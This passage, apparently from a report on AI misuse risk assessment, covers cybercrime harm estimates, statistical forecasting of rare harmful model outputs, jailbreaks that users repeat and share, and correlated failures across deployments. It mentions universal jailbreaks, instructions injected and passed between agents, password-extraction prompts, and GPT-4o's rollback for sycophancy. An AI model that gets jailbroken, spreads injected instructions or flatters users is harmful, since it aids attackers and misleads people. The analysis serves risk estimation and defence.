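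The table shows what Anterola and colleagues assume for public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, with harm in billions of dollars a year. They calculated the fifth column, which includes only the harm from new attempts. In the last column, existing attackers also reach the higher success rate, except in the four kinds of elite attack.

| Kind of attack | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Success rate (existing → new attempts) | Added harm, new attempts only | Added harm, existing attackers improve too |
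|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account details | 80 | 20% | 10% → 12% | 19.2 | 35.2 |
| Common malware | 40 | 15% | 10% → 12% | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| Business email fraud | 85 | 15% | 17% → 20% | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 55 | 10% | 20% → 30% | 8.3 | 35.8 |
| Ransomware against large firms | 100 | 10% | 50% → 60% | 12.0 | 32.0 |
| Data theft from large firms | 50 | 10% | 50% → 60% | 6.0 | 16.0 |
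| Four kinds of elite attack | 90 | 2–5% | 10–20% → 1% or less | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 500 | | | 67.9 | 164.4 |

The first four rows cover the two least skilled tiers of attacker, the source of about 73% of the $67.9 billion.

In the phishing row, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, and each success causes an average of $10,000 of harm. AI adds 16 million attempts, 12% of which succeed. That makes 1.92 million extra successes and $19.2 billion of extra harm.

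This leaves the original 80 million attempts unchanged. If the people behind them use the same model and also succeed 12% of the time, they gain 1.6 million successes, worth another $16 billion, and the row's total rises to $35.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues' general formula would include this gain, because it subtracts all the harm without AI from all the harm with it. In the table, however, they define the 12% as the success rate of the new attempts only, although the model would presumably help experienced criminals as well as newcomers.

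Applying the same correction to the first six rows adds $96.5 billion, which brings the total to about $164 billion, or 2.4 times the published figure. This assumes that every existing attacker uses the model. If half of them do, the total is about $116 billion.

### Is $67.9 billion an upper bound?

Anterola and colleagues call their total an upper bound because it leaves out the ways AI helps defenders. They estimate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if this help prevented half of the added harm from the two least skilled tiers, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of that harm.

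The largest reduction they consider is about $50 billion, while the gains of existing attackers, which the estimate leaves out, could add almost twice as much. The $67.9 billion is therefore an upper bound only if few existing attackers use the model or defenders benefit a great deal. Defensive AI would have to prevent 83% of the added harm from the two least skilled tiers to bring the corrected total of $164 billion down to $67.9 billion.

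Defenders might do even better than Anterola and colleagues assume, because AI could also reduce existing crime. If it cut the $500 billion baseline by 14%, it would save about $70 billion, more than their estimate of the added harm. An assessor who only wants to limit misuse risk can leave out this benefit, but then she can't conclude that releasing the model would do more harm than good.

The way Anterola and colleagues divide up the baseline also affects the answer. They chose the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage for each row so that the ten rows add up to $500 billion. For new attempts, the calculation simplifies to

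added harm = baseline harm × share of extra attempts × (new success rate / existing success rate)

For ransomware against large firms, this is $100 billion × 0.10 × (0.60 / 0.50), or $12 billion. The 60% is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network. It doesn't measure how often criminals succeed against real companies. Elsewhere, Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for the individual steps of such an attack, taken mostly from Murray and colleagues, and get 8.4%. They say they haven't resolved this sevenfold difference.

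With a baseline harm of $100 billion, the row adds $1.7 billion if newcomers succeed 8.4% of the time. It adds $71 billion if 8.4% is instead the success rate of existing attackers and newcomers with AI succeed 60% of the time. An assessor who wants an upper bound therefore needs evidence of how often attackers succeed today, as well as how much their crimes cost.

Most of the total also doesn't depend on how well the model performed in that simulation. Anterola and colleagues still estimate about $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, nearly all of it from less skilled crime. The other $18 billion depends on the ability that sets Mythos Preview apart from earlier models. If weaker models that are already public can help with phishing and email fraud just as well, most of the $67.9 billion would occur even if the developer never released this one.

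## From a test set to millions of requests

The estimates so far have counted attempts by people, but developers usually test a model one answer at a time. Evaluators might send it a thousand harmful queries and find that it refuses them all, but after release it may receive billions of requests.

If each request has a probability p of producing a harmful output, and the requests are independent, the chance that none of n requests does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore

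1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that happens once in a million requests, the formula gives these results.

| Requests | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 1,000 |

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each request, a test with a thousand queries would almost certainly miss it. A service with a billion requests would produce it about a thousand times. At a million requests, the expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of none.

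The true rate could also be much higher than one in a million. A thousand refusals with no failures are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million requests, by the bound for trials in which nobody succeeds.

Larger tests help only up to a point, because to see about ten failures at a rate of one in a million, evaluators would have to collect and judge ten million answers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) consider simple sampling infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The alternative is to extrapolate from a smaller test.

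### Forecasting the riskiest query

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 9,999 times and answer it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's "elicitation probability". Two queries that the model refused in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest probabilities in the test show how close it came to producing a harmful answer.

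Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test query and keep the ten highest values. In a test of 1,000 queries, these run from roughly the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten points:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they extend the line to the point where S is 1/n, which gives

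ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and then convert the score back to a probability. (The paper prints log n − b, which looks like a misprint, since it doesn't follow from the line before.)

If we write p as 10⁻ᵏ, the double logarithm means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides k by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴, so k halves from 8 to 4. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is then 10⁻², and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is 10⁻¹. The method therefore predicts that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one with a 10% chance of a harmful answer, even though no query in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance.

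The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line, which depends on only ten points. If k falls by 30% with each tenfold increase instead of 50%, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a 1.1% chance of a harmful answer, about a ninth of the forecast.

### How far off the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They made forecasts based on samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

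Jones and colleagues compare the tail method with a "log-normal" method, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. The log-normal method fits the curve to the whole test set, so it depends mostly on typical queries, while the tail method uses only the riskiest ones. The table gives the mean absolute log error of both methods for three kinds of forecast.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
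|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query | 1.672 (47-fold) | 2.371 (235-fold) |
| Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level | 0.800 (6-fold) | 3.655 (4,500-fold) |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once | 1.286 (19-fold) | 2.523 (330-fold) |

The logarithms are to base 10, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. An error of 1.672 is a factor of 10^1.672, or about 47. If the true chance was one in 1,000, a forecast with this error would be either about 4.7% or about one in 47,000.

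Most forecasts for the riskiest query did better than this, with 72% coming within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority of very bad forecasts must have raised the average. If the 72% and the 1.672 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favourable figure of 86% within a factor of ten for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Larger tests reduced the typical error for the riskiest query, averaged over the deployment sizes, from about 105-fold with 100 test queries to 22-fold with 1,000.

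The direction of the error also matters when the estimate is meant to be an upper bound. The tail method underestimated the risk of the riskiest query in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method in 72%. Parulekar and Liu found in their own experiments, on very small models, that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. When they penalised underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could do better than a less biased one. An assessor who wants an upper bound should therefore add a margin to the forecast, and the results above suggest that a factor of ten may not be enough.

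She also has to extrapolate much further than Jones and colleagues did. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their tests, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked it there.

### Measuring rare outputs more cheaply

In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. This is quick, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled up to 500 answers per query and looked for a key term in each. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold, partly because the probabilities were much higher, leaving less room for large errors. However, sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute.

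In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sample from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. To correct for the change, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those has a weight of 1/5,000, the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 tries to find even one harmful answer.

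In the paper's tests, this method gave roughly the same estimates as ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model but an outside assessor usually can't.

Their results also show that testing one answer per query can miss most of the queries a model would answer harfully if asked repeatedly. They put 313 harmful queries to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each query once, using the most likely words, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. After 10,000 random answers per query, Llama had answered 74% of the queries harmfully at least once and Qwen 64%.

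An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes also accumulate as more answers are sampled. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a query that never produced a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples. Evaluators should therefore check the few flagged answers by hand.

With a risk estimate for each query, Angell and colleagues can calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above some level τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less, the chance is

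1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 99.9% of queries have at most a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries has a chance above 1%. The model may still answer that query harmlessly.

To check the formula, they had a language model reword 309 of the queries 25 times each. They randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. The formula predicted the deployment results well.

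This was an easy test, though, because the test set almost certainly contained some version of every question. The chance that all 25 versions of a given question would end up in the deployment set was about one in 7,500. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar questions, but not about new questions. The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the risks measured in the test set. If no test query has a risk above τ, the measured F(τ) is 1, and the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero however large n becomes. The assessor then needs a fitted tail like the one Jones and colleagues use.

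### When the test misses a kind of request

Both methods assume that the test queries resemble the requests the model will receive. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast by Jones and colleagues on prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real chatbot conversations. For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 63.

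Offensive language is a poor proxy for help with an attack, but both sets of prompts came from the same pool, so the result shows that the forecast can fail even when the users don't change. Schwarzer and Niekum say it may have failed because the highest scores don't follow a straight line, or because the test set was too small to include a rare and riskier kind of prompt.

They designed another experiment to have the second problem. A model had to keep a password secret, and the kind of prompt most effective at extracting it made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of that kind, while a deployment of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. A forecast based only on the common prompts could not have predicted how the model would respond to the rare ones.

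A change in users makes this worse and can be very hard to detect. Suppose real requests match the test except that two in a million are of a new and much more dangerous kind. A sample of 1,000 real requests would have a 0.2% chance of including one, and a million requests an 86% chance. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical on average and still differ by any amount in their riskiest queries.

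The assessor can allow for some of this difference. If she thinks high-risk queries could be up to 100 times as common in real use as in the test, she can forecast for 100n queries instead of n. This works only for kinds of query that the test includes, because multiplying zero queries by 100 still gives zero.

Developers can test a new model on past conversations with a similar model they already run. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from such tests with how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 misbehaved in use. Differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that didn't work the same way, caused more error than changes in the conversations. Changes in the conversations could matter more for misuse, because a model with a new dangerous capability may attract people who had no reason to use the old one.

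### When users repeat and share what works

The assumption that requests are independent also fails for determined actors, who choose their queries, ask again after a refusal, and may tell others what worked. Jones and colleagues say they considered only actors who do not adapt their queries to the model.

A user can get a harmful answer just by repeating a query. If a query has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the query can also raise the chance. Angell and colleagues took 100 harmful queries and sampled 100 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries, but to 61% when they used the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

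An average failure rate doesn't show how much a user gains by trying again. A rate of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of working, or that one query in a million works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed query achieves nothing, but anyone who finds the query that works can keep using it and share it.

When users share methods for getting harmful outputs, failures come in clusters. Suppose a deployment produces an average of one harmful output a year. If requests are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one in a year and almost no chance of ten. But the same average could come from a 1% chance that someone finds and shares a method that produces 100. Assuming independence would then put the chance of any failure at 63% instead of 1%, and make a year with 100 seem practically impossible. The average is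 the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on independence, but clustering changes how many of the outputs reach the same person, which matters a great deal if an attack needs more than one.

### From harmful outputs to attempts

A harmful output may not lead to an attack. Many of the people who receive one are curious or are testing the model. The answer may be wrong, or no better than what a search engine would have found, and even someone who intends harm may need many useful answers. The forecasts above don't measure any of this, so the assessor has to estimate separately how many attempted attacks the harmful outputs would lead to.

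An attempt is "advanced" here if the actor gets enough useful answers to improve their chance of success. If each attempt needs r useful answers, the number of attempts advanced can't be more than

harmful outputs × share that goes to actors × share that is useful / r

because each advanced attempt uses up at least r of the answers. (If actors pass answers to each other, one answer can serve several attempts, and the assessor has to count it once for each.) The number also can't exceed N, the total number of attempts.

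In an invented example, a model receives a billion requests a year and gives a harmful answer about extortion attacks to one in 100,000. That makes 10,000 harmful outputs. If 2% go to people attempting an attack, half of those are useful, and an attempt needs 20 useful answers, the model helps with at most five attempts. As in the original extortion case, it raises their success rate from 2% to 10%, and each success costs $5 million. The uplift is 5 × 0.08 × $5 million, or $2 million a year. An assessor who treated all 10,000 outputs as attacks with a 10% chance of success would get $5 billion.

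The 2% is a guess, and she should be wary of using it for an upper bound, since actors ask far more harmful questions than other users do. If all 10,000 outputs went to actors, the limit would be 250 attempts. When her estimate of N is only 20, she should assume that the model advances all 20. Counting outputs lowers the upper bound only when there are too few outputs to supply every actor.

For determined actors, it is better to start from the individual than from the total number of requests. Suppose an actor needs 20 different answers, and each request has a 1% chance of success. The table shows how likely he is to get all 20, depending on how many times he is willing to ask for each one. In the last column, the wording that gets him the first answer also gets him the other 19.

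| Tries per answer | Gets all 20 if each is independent | Gets all 20 if one wording works for all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 200 | 6% | 87% |
| 500 | 88% | 99% |

With 100 tries per answer, the assumption about independence changes the result from almost impossible to more likely than not. An upper bound should use the last column unless the developer has evidence that a successful wording soon stops working. Bans can reduce the number of tries, but only if they come early enough and the actor can't easily open another account.

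The red-team times that Clymer and colleagues use are more direct evidence about such actors, because they already reflect repetition, rewording and the reuse of whatever works. Forecasts from single queries are more useful for assessing people who ask a few times and give up, and for estimating how many harmful outputs a developer's monitoring will have to handle.

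## Combining the risk of many deployments

A misuser who fails with one model can try another, and a method that works on one may work on others. Whether an assessor can add up separate risk estimates for several deployments therefore depends on which total she wants. Expected harm is the average loss per year. The chance of any event is the probability of at least one serious incident in a year. The chance of a very large loss is the probability that the year's total loss passes some high level, for instance because many deployments fail at once. When deployments tend to fail together, as when harmful outputs come in clusters, expected harm doesn't change, the chance of any event falls, and the chance of a very large loss usually rises.

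### Twenty deployments

Suppose 20 deployments each have a 1% chance per year of a serious incident caused by misuse, and each incident costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year per deployment, or $200 million a year in total.

That total is the same whether or not the failures are linked, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages:

E(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) = E(L₁) + E(L₂) + … + E(Lₙ)

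Each L is the yearly loss through one deployment, and E means expected value. If the 20 deployments always fail together, they cause a loss of $20 billion about once a century, which is still $200 million a year on average. Upper bounds on expected harm add in the same way, so the two $90 million bounds in the earlier example give a combined bound of $180 million, however closely the deployments are linked. Adding them requires only that the assessor count each harm once, which is easy to get wrong when the same actors can use several models.

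The chance of any failure does depend on the links. If the deployments fail independently, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If they always fail together, it is 1%. It can never exceed 20%, which it reaches only if no two deployments ever fail in the same year. An assessor who knows nothing about the links can therefore still say that

largest single chance ≤ chance of any failure ≤ sum of all the chances

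The truth usually lies somewhere between independence and failing in unison, because some failures have a common cause, a shared weakness or event that makes several deployments fail together. Let c be the yearly chance that the common cause strikes, and q the chance that a deployment fails for reasons of its own. Then

chance of any failure = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

If half of each deployment's 1% comes from a common cause, c and q are both about 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 fails is about 10%. Reliability engineers call the share that comes from common causes the beta factor, which is 0.5 here.

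Using one number for all 20 deployments is crude, but the alternative is to estimate a separate link for each of the 190 pairs. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which removes the need for such estimates but is rarely justified.

| | Never fail in the same year | Independent | Half from a common cause | Always fail together |
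|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20% | 18.2% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $1 billion | $2.1 billion | $11 billion | $20 billion |

If deployments fail independently, five failures in one year are almost impossible. If a common cause accounts for half the risk, the chance is 1 in 200. If society could recover from one or two such incidents but not from 20 at once, the common-cause case (third column) is far worse than the independent case (second column), even though it has fewer years with any failure.

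### The worst years

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) applies two measures of large losses from finance to businesses that use AI. "Value at risk" is the level that losses have a given probability of not exceeding. Insurers call the 99% value at risk for yearly losses the 1-in-100-year loss. "Expected shortfall" is the average loss in the years when losses exceed that level, and the last row of the table gives it for the worst 1% of years.

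An assessor who looks only at the 1-in-100-year loss could wrongly conclude that a common cause makes the deployments safer. If the 20 deployments are independent, the 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year losses are both $2 billion. If half the risk comes from a common cause, the 1-in-100-year loss falls to $1 billion, but the 1-in-250-year loss rises to $20 billion.

Adding up values at risk can also understate the combined risk. Each deployment has no failures in 99% of years, so its 1-in-100-year loss is zero, and so is the sum across all 20 deployments. Adding up expected shortfalls doesn't understate the risk. Each deployment's average loss in its worst 1% of years is $1 billion, and the sum, $20 billion, is at least as large as the combined figure in every column of the table. The sum is therefore a valid upper bound when the assessor knows nothing about how the deployments' failures are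 linked.

Assuming that everything fails together is not always the cautious choice, though. Suppose the 20 deployments run on four different models, five on each, and all the deployments on a model fail together. If the four models fail independently, the chance of five or more failures in a year is 3.9%, nearly four times what it would be if all 20 deployments always failed together. For any pattern of links,

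chance of at least k failures ≤ expected number of failures / k

because k or more failures can't happen so often that they alone exceed the expected number. With 0.2 expected failures and k at 5, the limit is 4%, so the four models come close to the worst case.

Errors in the estimates can also be correlated even when the deployments are unrelated. Suppose each deployment has an expected harm of $10 million, with a standard deviation of $3 million and normally distributed errors. The 95th percentile for one deployment is $14.9 million, and adding that figure across 20 deployments gives $299 million. If the assessor's errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 95th percentile for the total is $222 million. But if she used the same guess about the number of attackers for all 20 deployments, and that guess is the main source of error, the errors don't cancel out and the 95th percentile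 for the total is about $299 million.

### What insurers worry about

Insurers have reason to study these links because an event that hits thousands of customers at once can bankrupt them. They call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if the market for insuring AI agents grows, but the contributors also include academics and staff of insurers and AI developers.

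They distinguish three sources. One is a single point of failure, meaning something that many deployments rely on. Three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because many people found the model sycophantic. A weakness in a model's safeguards would spread to the products built on it in the same way, although that update wasn't a case of misuse.

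Correlated losses occur when an outside trigger affects deployments that aren't directly connected. One example is a "universal" jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works on many models. Another is a court ruling that makes developers liable for more kinds of harm. Such a ruling matters to an insurer, who would have to pay more claims, but an assessor of misuse can ignore it because it changes who pays for the harm, not how much harm occurs.

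Systemic interaction means that agents affect each other, so that a problem in one can spread. An attacker might plant instructions that one agent passes on to the next, for example. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this with a formula that epidemiologists also use. If each compromised agent compromises R others on average, and R is above 1, a large outbreak reaches a share S of all agents, where

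S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

When R is 0.9, outbreaks die out after reaching a few agents. When R is 1.5, an outbreak can reach 58% of agents. Dividing the agents into ten groups that can't communicate would limit an outbreak from a single starting point to 5.8% of all agents, but an attacker who could start one in every group would still reach 58%. In a misuse estimate, spread between agents mostly increases the damage per success, because one successful attempt can harm the users of many deployments.

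Trout and colleagues think several things reduce these risks. Developers run different kinds of models with different weaknesses, and they patch weaknesses quickly. Most companies that build on one developer's model also have another's ready as a backup. By July 2026, researchers had demonstrated attacks that could affect nearly all AI agents, but none had lasted long or caused a major loss.

Only some of this reassurance applies to misuse. A backup model keeps a product running during an outage, but it doesn't stop a misuser, who may see it as another model to try. Fast patching does help, since a weakness open for a week gives actors less time than one open for a year. It helps less than the 52-fold difference in time suggests, because news of a weakness can concentrate many attempts into that week.

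A common cause can also be a gain in abilities, with no flaw involved. Trout and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, whose release changed the risks because agents could do more. In a misuse estimate, such a release could raise the number of attempts and their success rate for many targets on the same day.

For now, insurers deal with accumulation by refusing to cover some events, such as a widespread outage at a model developer, and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. These limits protect insurers but leave victims with the rest of the loss. Anyone assessing the risk to the public has to include that uninsured loss, and would also need to know which deployments share a model, a cloud company or important tools. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks this.

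### Sites with several reactors

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when several reactors share a site. Regulators worldwide use core damage frequency, the expected number of times per year that an accident damages a reactor's core. Knowing this frequency for each reactor isn't enough to work out how likely two are to fail together.

Suppose two reactors each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year. If they are independent, the chance of damage to both is 1 in 100 million. If 5% of each reactor's risk comes from a common cause, the chance of damage to both is about 1 in 200,000, or 500 times higher, while the chance of damage to at least one barely changes. The tsunami that flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was a common cause of this kind, and it led to meltdowns in three reactors.

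*Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) sorts the links between reactors into four categories. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI misuse.

| Link between reactors | Possible counterpart in AI misuse |
|---|---|
| An event in one reactor causes an event in another | Someone uses one model to break into the developer of another |
| Reactors share the same equipment | Several products rely on the same model or the same identity-check supplier |
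| Similar equipment or staff fail for the same reason | A jailbreak works on several models because their developers trained them in similar ways |
| An outside event, such as an earthquake, flood or power cut, affects all of them | Someone publishes stolen weights, or a conflict brings in more attackers |

The list helps an assessor look for common causes, but she won't find them all. In common cause analysis, engineers name the events that could trigger several faults at once, such as an aircraft engine bursting and sending debris into other parts. Software like the tool in *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) then calculates how likely the whole system is to fail, treating every fault outside the named common causes as independent. If the engineers miss a common cause, the software will therefore underestimate the chance of many failures at once. The assessor can allow for this by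 setting the beta factor higher than the causes on her list justify.

Even in the nuclear industry, some people dispute the results. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the calculation can't account for links between a reactor's protections and the events that test them, and so tends to understate the risk. They also point out that core damage is too rare to check the figure by direct observation. Both criticisms apply more strongly to misuse. In particular, an attacker may well wait for a weakness in a model's safeguards, whereas the timing of an earthquake doesn't depend on whether a reactor's pumps are working.

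Methods for combining risk across nuclear reactors are less helpful when one AI model can substitute for another. Each reactor has its own fuel, so damage to two reactors does more harm than damage to one. But two AI models can offer the same help to the same person, so the second may add no further harm.

### How closely do AI systems fail together?

A bank with many independent risks needs less money in reserve than the total it would need to cover each risk separately. This reduction is called a diversification credit. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, argue that an institution should get no such credit for agents built on the same model, because the agents' failures have a correlation "near one". They say the institution should add up the risks as if all the agents would fail at the same time.

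They prove a weaker claim, that common risk doesn't shrink however many deployments there are. In their model, the average loss per deployment in the worst years approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

M is each deployment's loss when the common cause occurs, p is the yearly chance that it does, 1 − τ is the share of years that count as the worst, and μ is the average loss from a deployment's own causes. The formula holds when p is no larger than 1 − τ. In the example with half the risk from a common cause, this is $1 billion × 0.5% / 1% + $5 million, or $505 million per deployment. Without the common cause, the figure per deployment would fall towards the average loss as the number of deployments grew.

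The proof requires some common risk but doesn't show how much there is. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation suggests that a correlation near one is too high. They calculated the reserve each agent would need to cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. An agent on its own needed $2,245, each of 256 independent agents needed $153, and each of 256 agents sharing a model needed $782. The reserve with a shared model was five times as large as for independent agents, but still only 35% of what a single agent needed. If the agents had all failed together, each would have needed the full $2,245.

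Nagaraj and Lee set the correlation at 0.55 for this simulation. This is a weaker link than it may seem, because the correlation is between hidden variables that trigger a failure only when they pass a threshold. If two deployments each fail 1% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.55 means that when one fails, the other also fails about 16% of the time. Perrier lists other ways to model such links, some of which make extreme events more likely to occur together. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative, so neither 0.55 nor "near one" is a measurement.

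Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, and the highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Correlations are lower on everyday calculations. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found that the successes and failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a correlation of 0.65, the highest of any pair, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and most other models had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54.

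Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. If that pattern holds, models may share more weaknesses as they improve.

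Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how much pairs of models shared errors, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They judged how similar two models' writing was by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their answers. The most similar pairs averaged 0.17 on the error scale, and the least similar averaged 0.09. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors on average than chance would produce, but both averages are much closer to 0 than to 1.

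None of these studies tested whether the same misuse attempt succeeds against several models. Two models might disagree on most exam questions and still share one rare weakness that attackers can exploit. The studies also mostly compare different models, whereas Nagaraj and Lee are concerned with many agents that use the same model, where a high correlation is more plausible. Kim and colleagues found that two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But two deployments of one model can have different filters, tools and users, so a method that works on one may fail on the other.

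The evidence therefore supports some common risk, but not a specific beta factor. As the beta factor for the 20 deployments rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the chance of any failure falls from 17% to 5%, while the average loss in the worst 1% of years rises from about $4 billion to about $16 billion. For a best estimate, the assessor should report such a range. For an upper bound, she should assume whatever dependence between failures makes the total she is reporting worst. This means adding the deployments' chances of failure to bound the chance of any failure, and adding their expected shortfalls to bound the average loss in the worst years.

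Attackers may also make a common cause more likely. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the reward for finding a weakness in a shared model can grow with the number of deployments, while the effort needed to find it stays the same. In that case, p rises as more companies adopt the model.

### Counting each actor once

So far, we have assumed that each deployment adds its own separate harm, but this is often untrue in misuse estimates. Suppose 100 actors each make one attempt a year. They succeed 0.1% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with any one of 20 equivalent models. The expected number of successes a year is 0.1 without AI and 1 with it, so the models together add 0.9.

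If 20 developers each assess their own model as though it were the only one, each will correctly find that it would add 0.9 successes. Adding up their results gives 18, which is impossible because all 100 attempts together are expected to produce only one success.

Adding up the marginal risk of each model gives the opposite error, because it underestimates the total. Each developer could correctly say that its own model adds no risk, since actors already have 19 others that are just as good. The marginal risks then sum to zero, although the true total is 0.9. A policy that looked only at marginal risk would never object to any of the 20 models.

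The solution is to add up misuse over actors, not over models:

total uplift = sum over all actors of (P with every available model − P without AI)

Here P is one actor's chance of success in the year. If the models also lead new people to make attempts, the assessor adds their expected successes, counting each person once. She can take the number of actors in each tier and estimate how often they would succeed with the best help they can get, without identifying anyone.

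The groups of actors who can use different models often overlap only partly. If 100 actors can use model A, 100 can use model B, and 40 of them can use both, there are 160 actors. If each actor gets 0.9 percentage points of uplift, the total is 1.44 added successes. Adding the two models' separate results would give 1.8, because it would count the 40 shared actors twice.

The same mistake can inflate estimates for a whole category of crime. If three developers released models as capable as Mythos Preview and each reported the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for public access, the sum would be $204 billion a year, but much of it would be the same crimes counted three times. Leaving out scenarios makes a total too low, but an assessor has no reason to expect that error to cancel the double counting.

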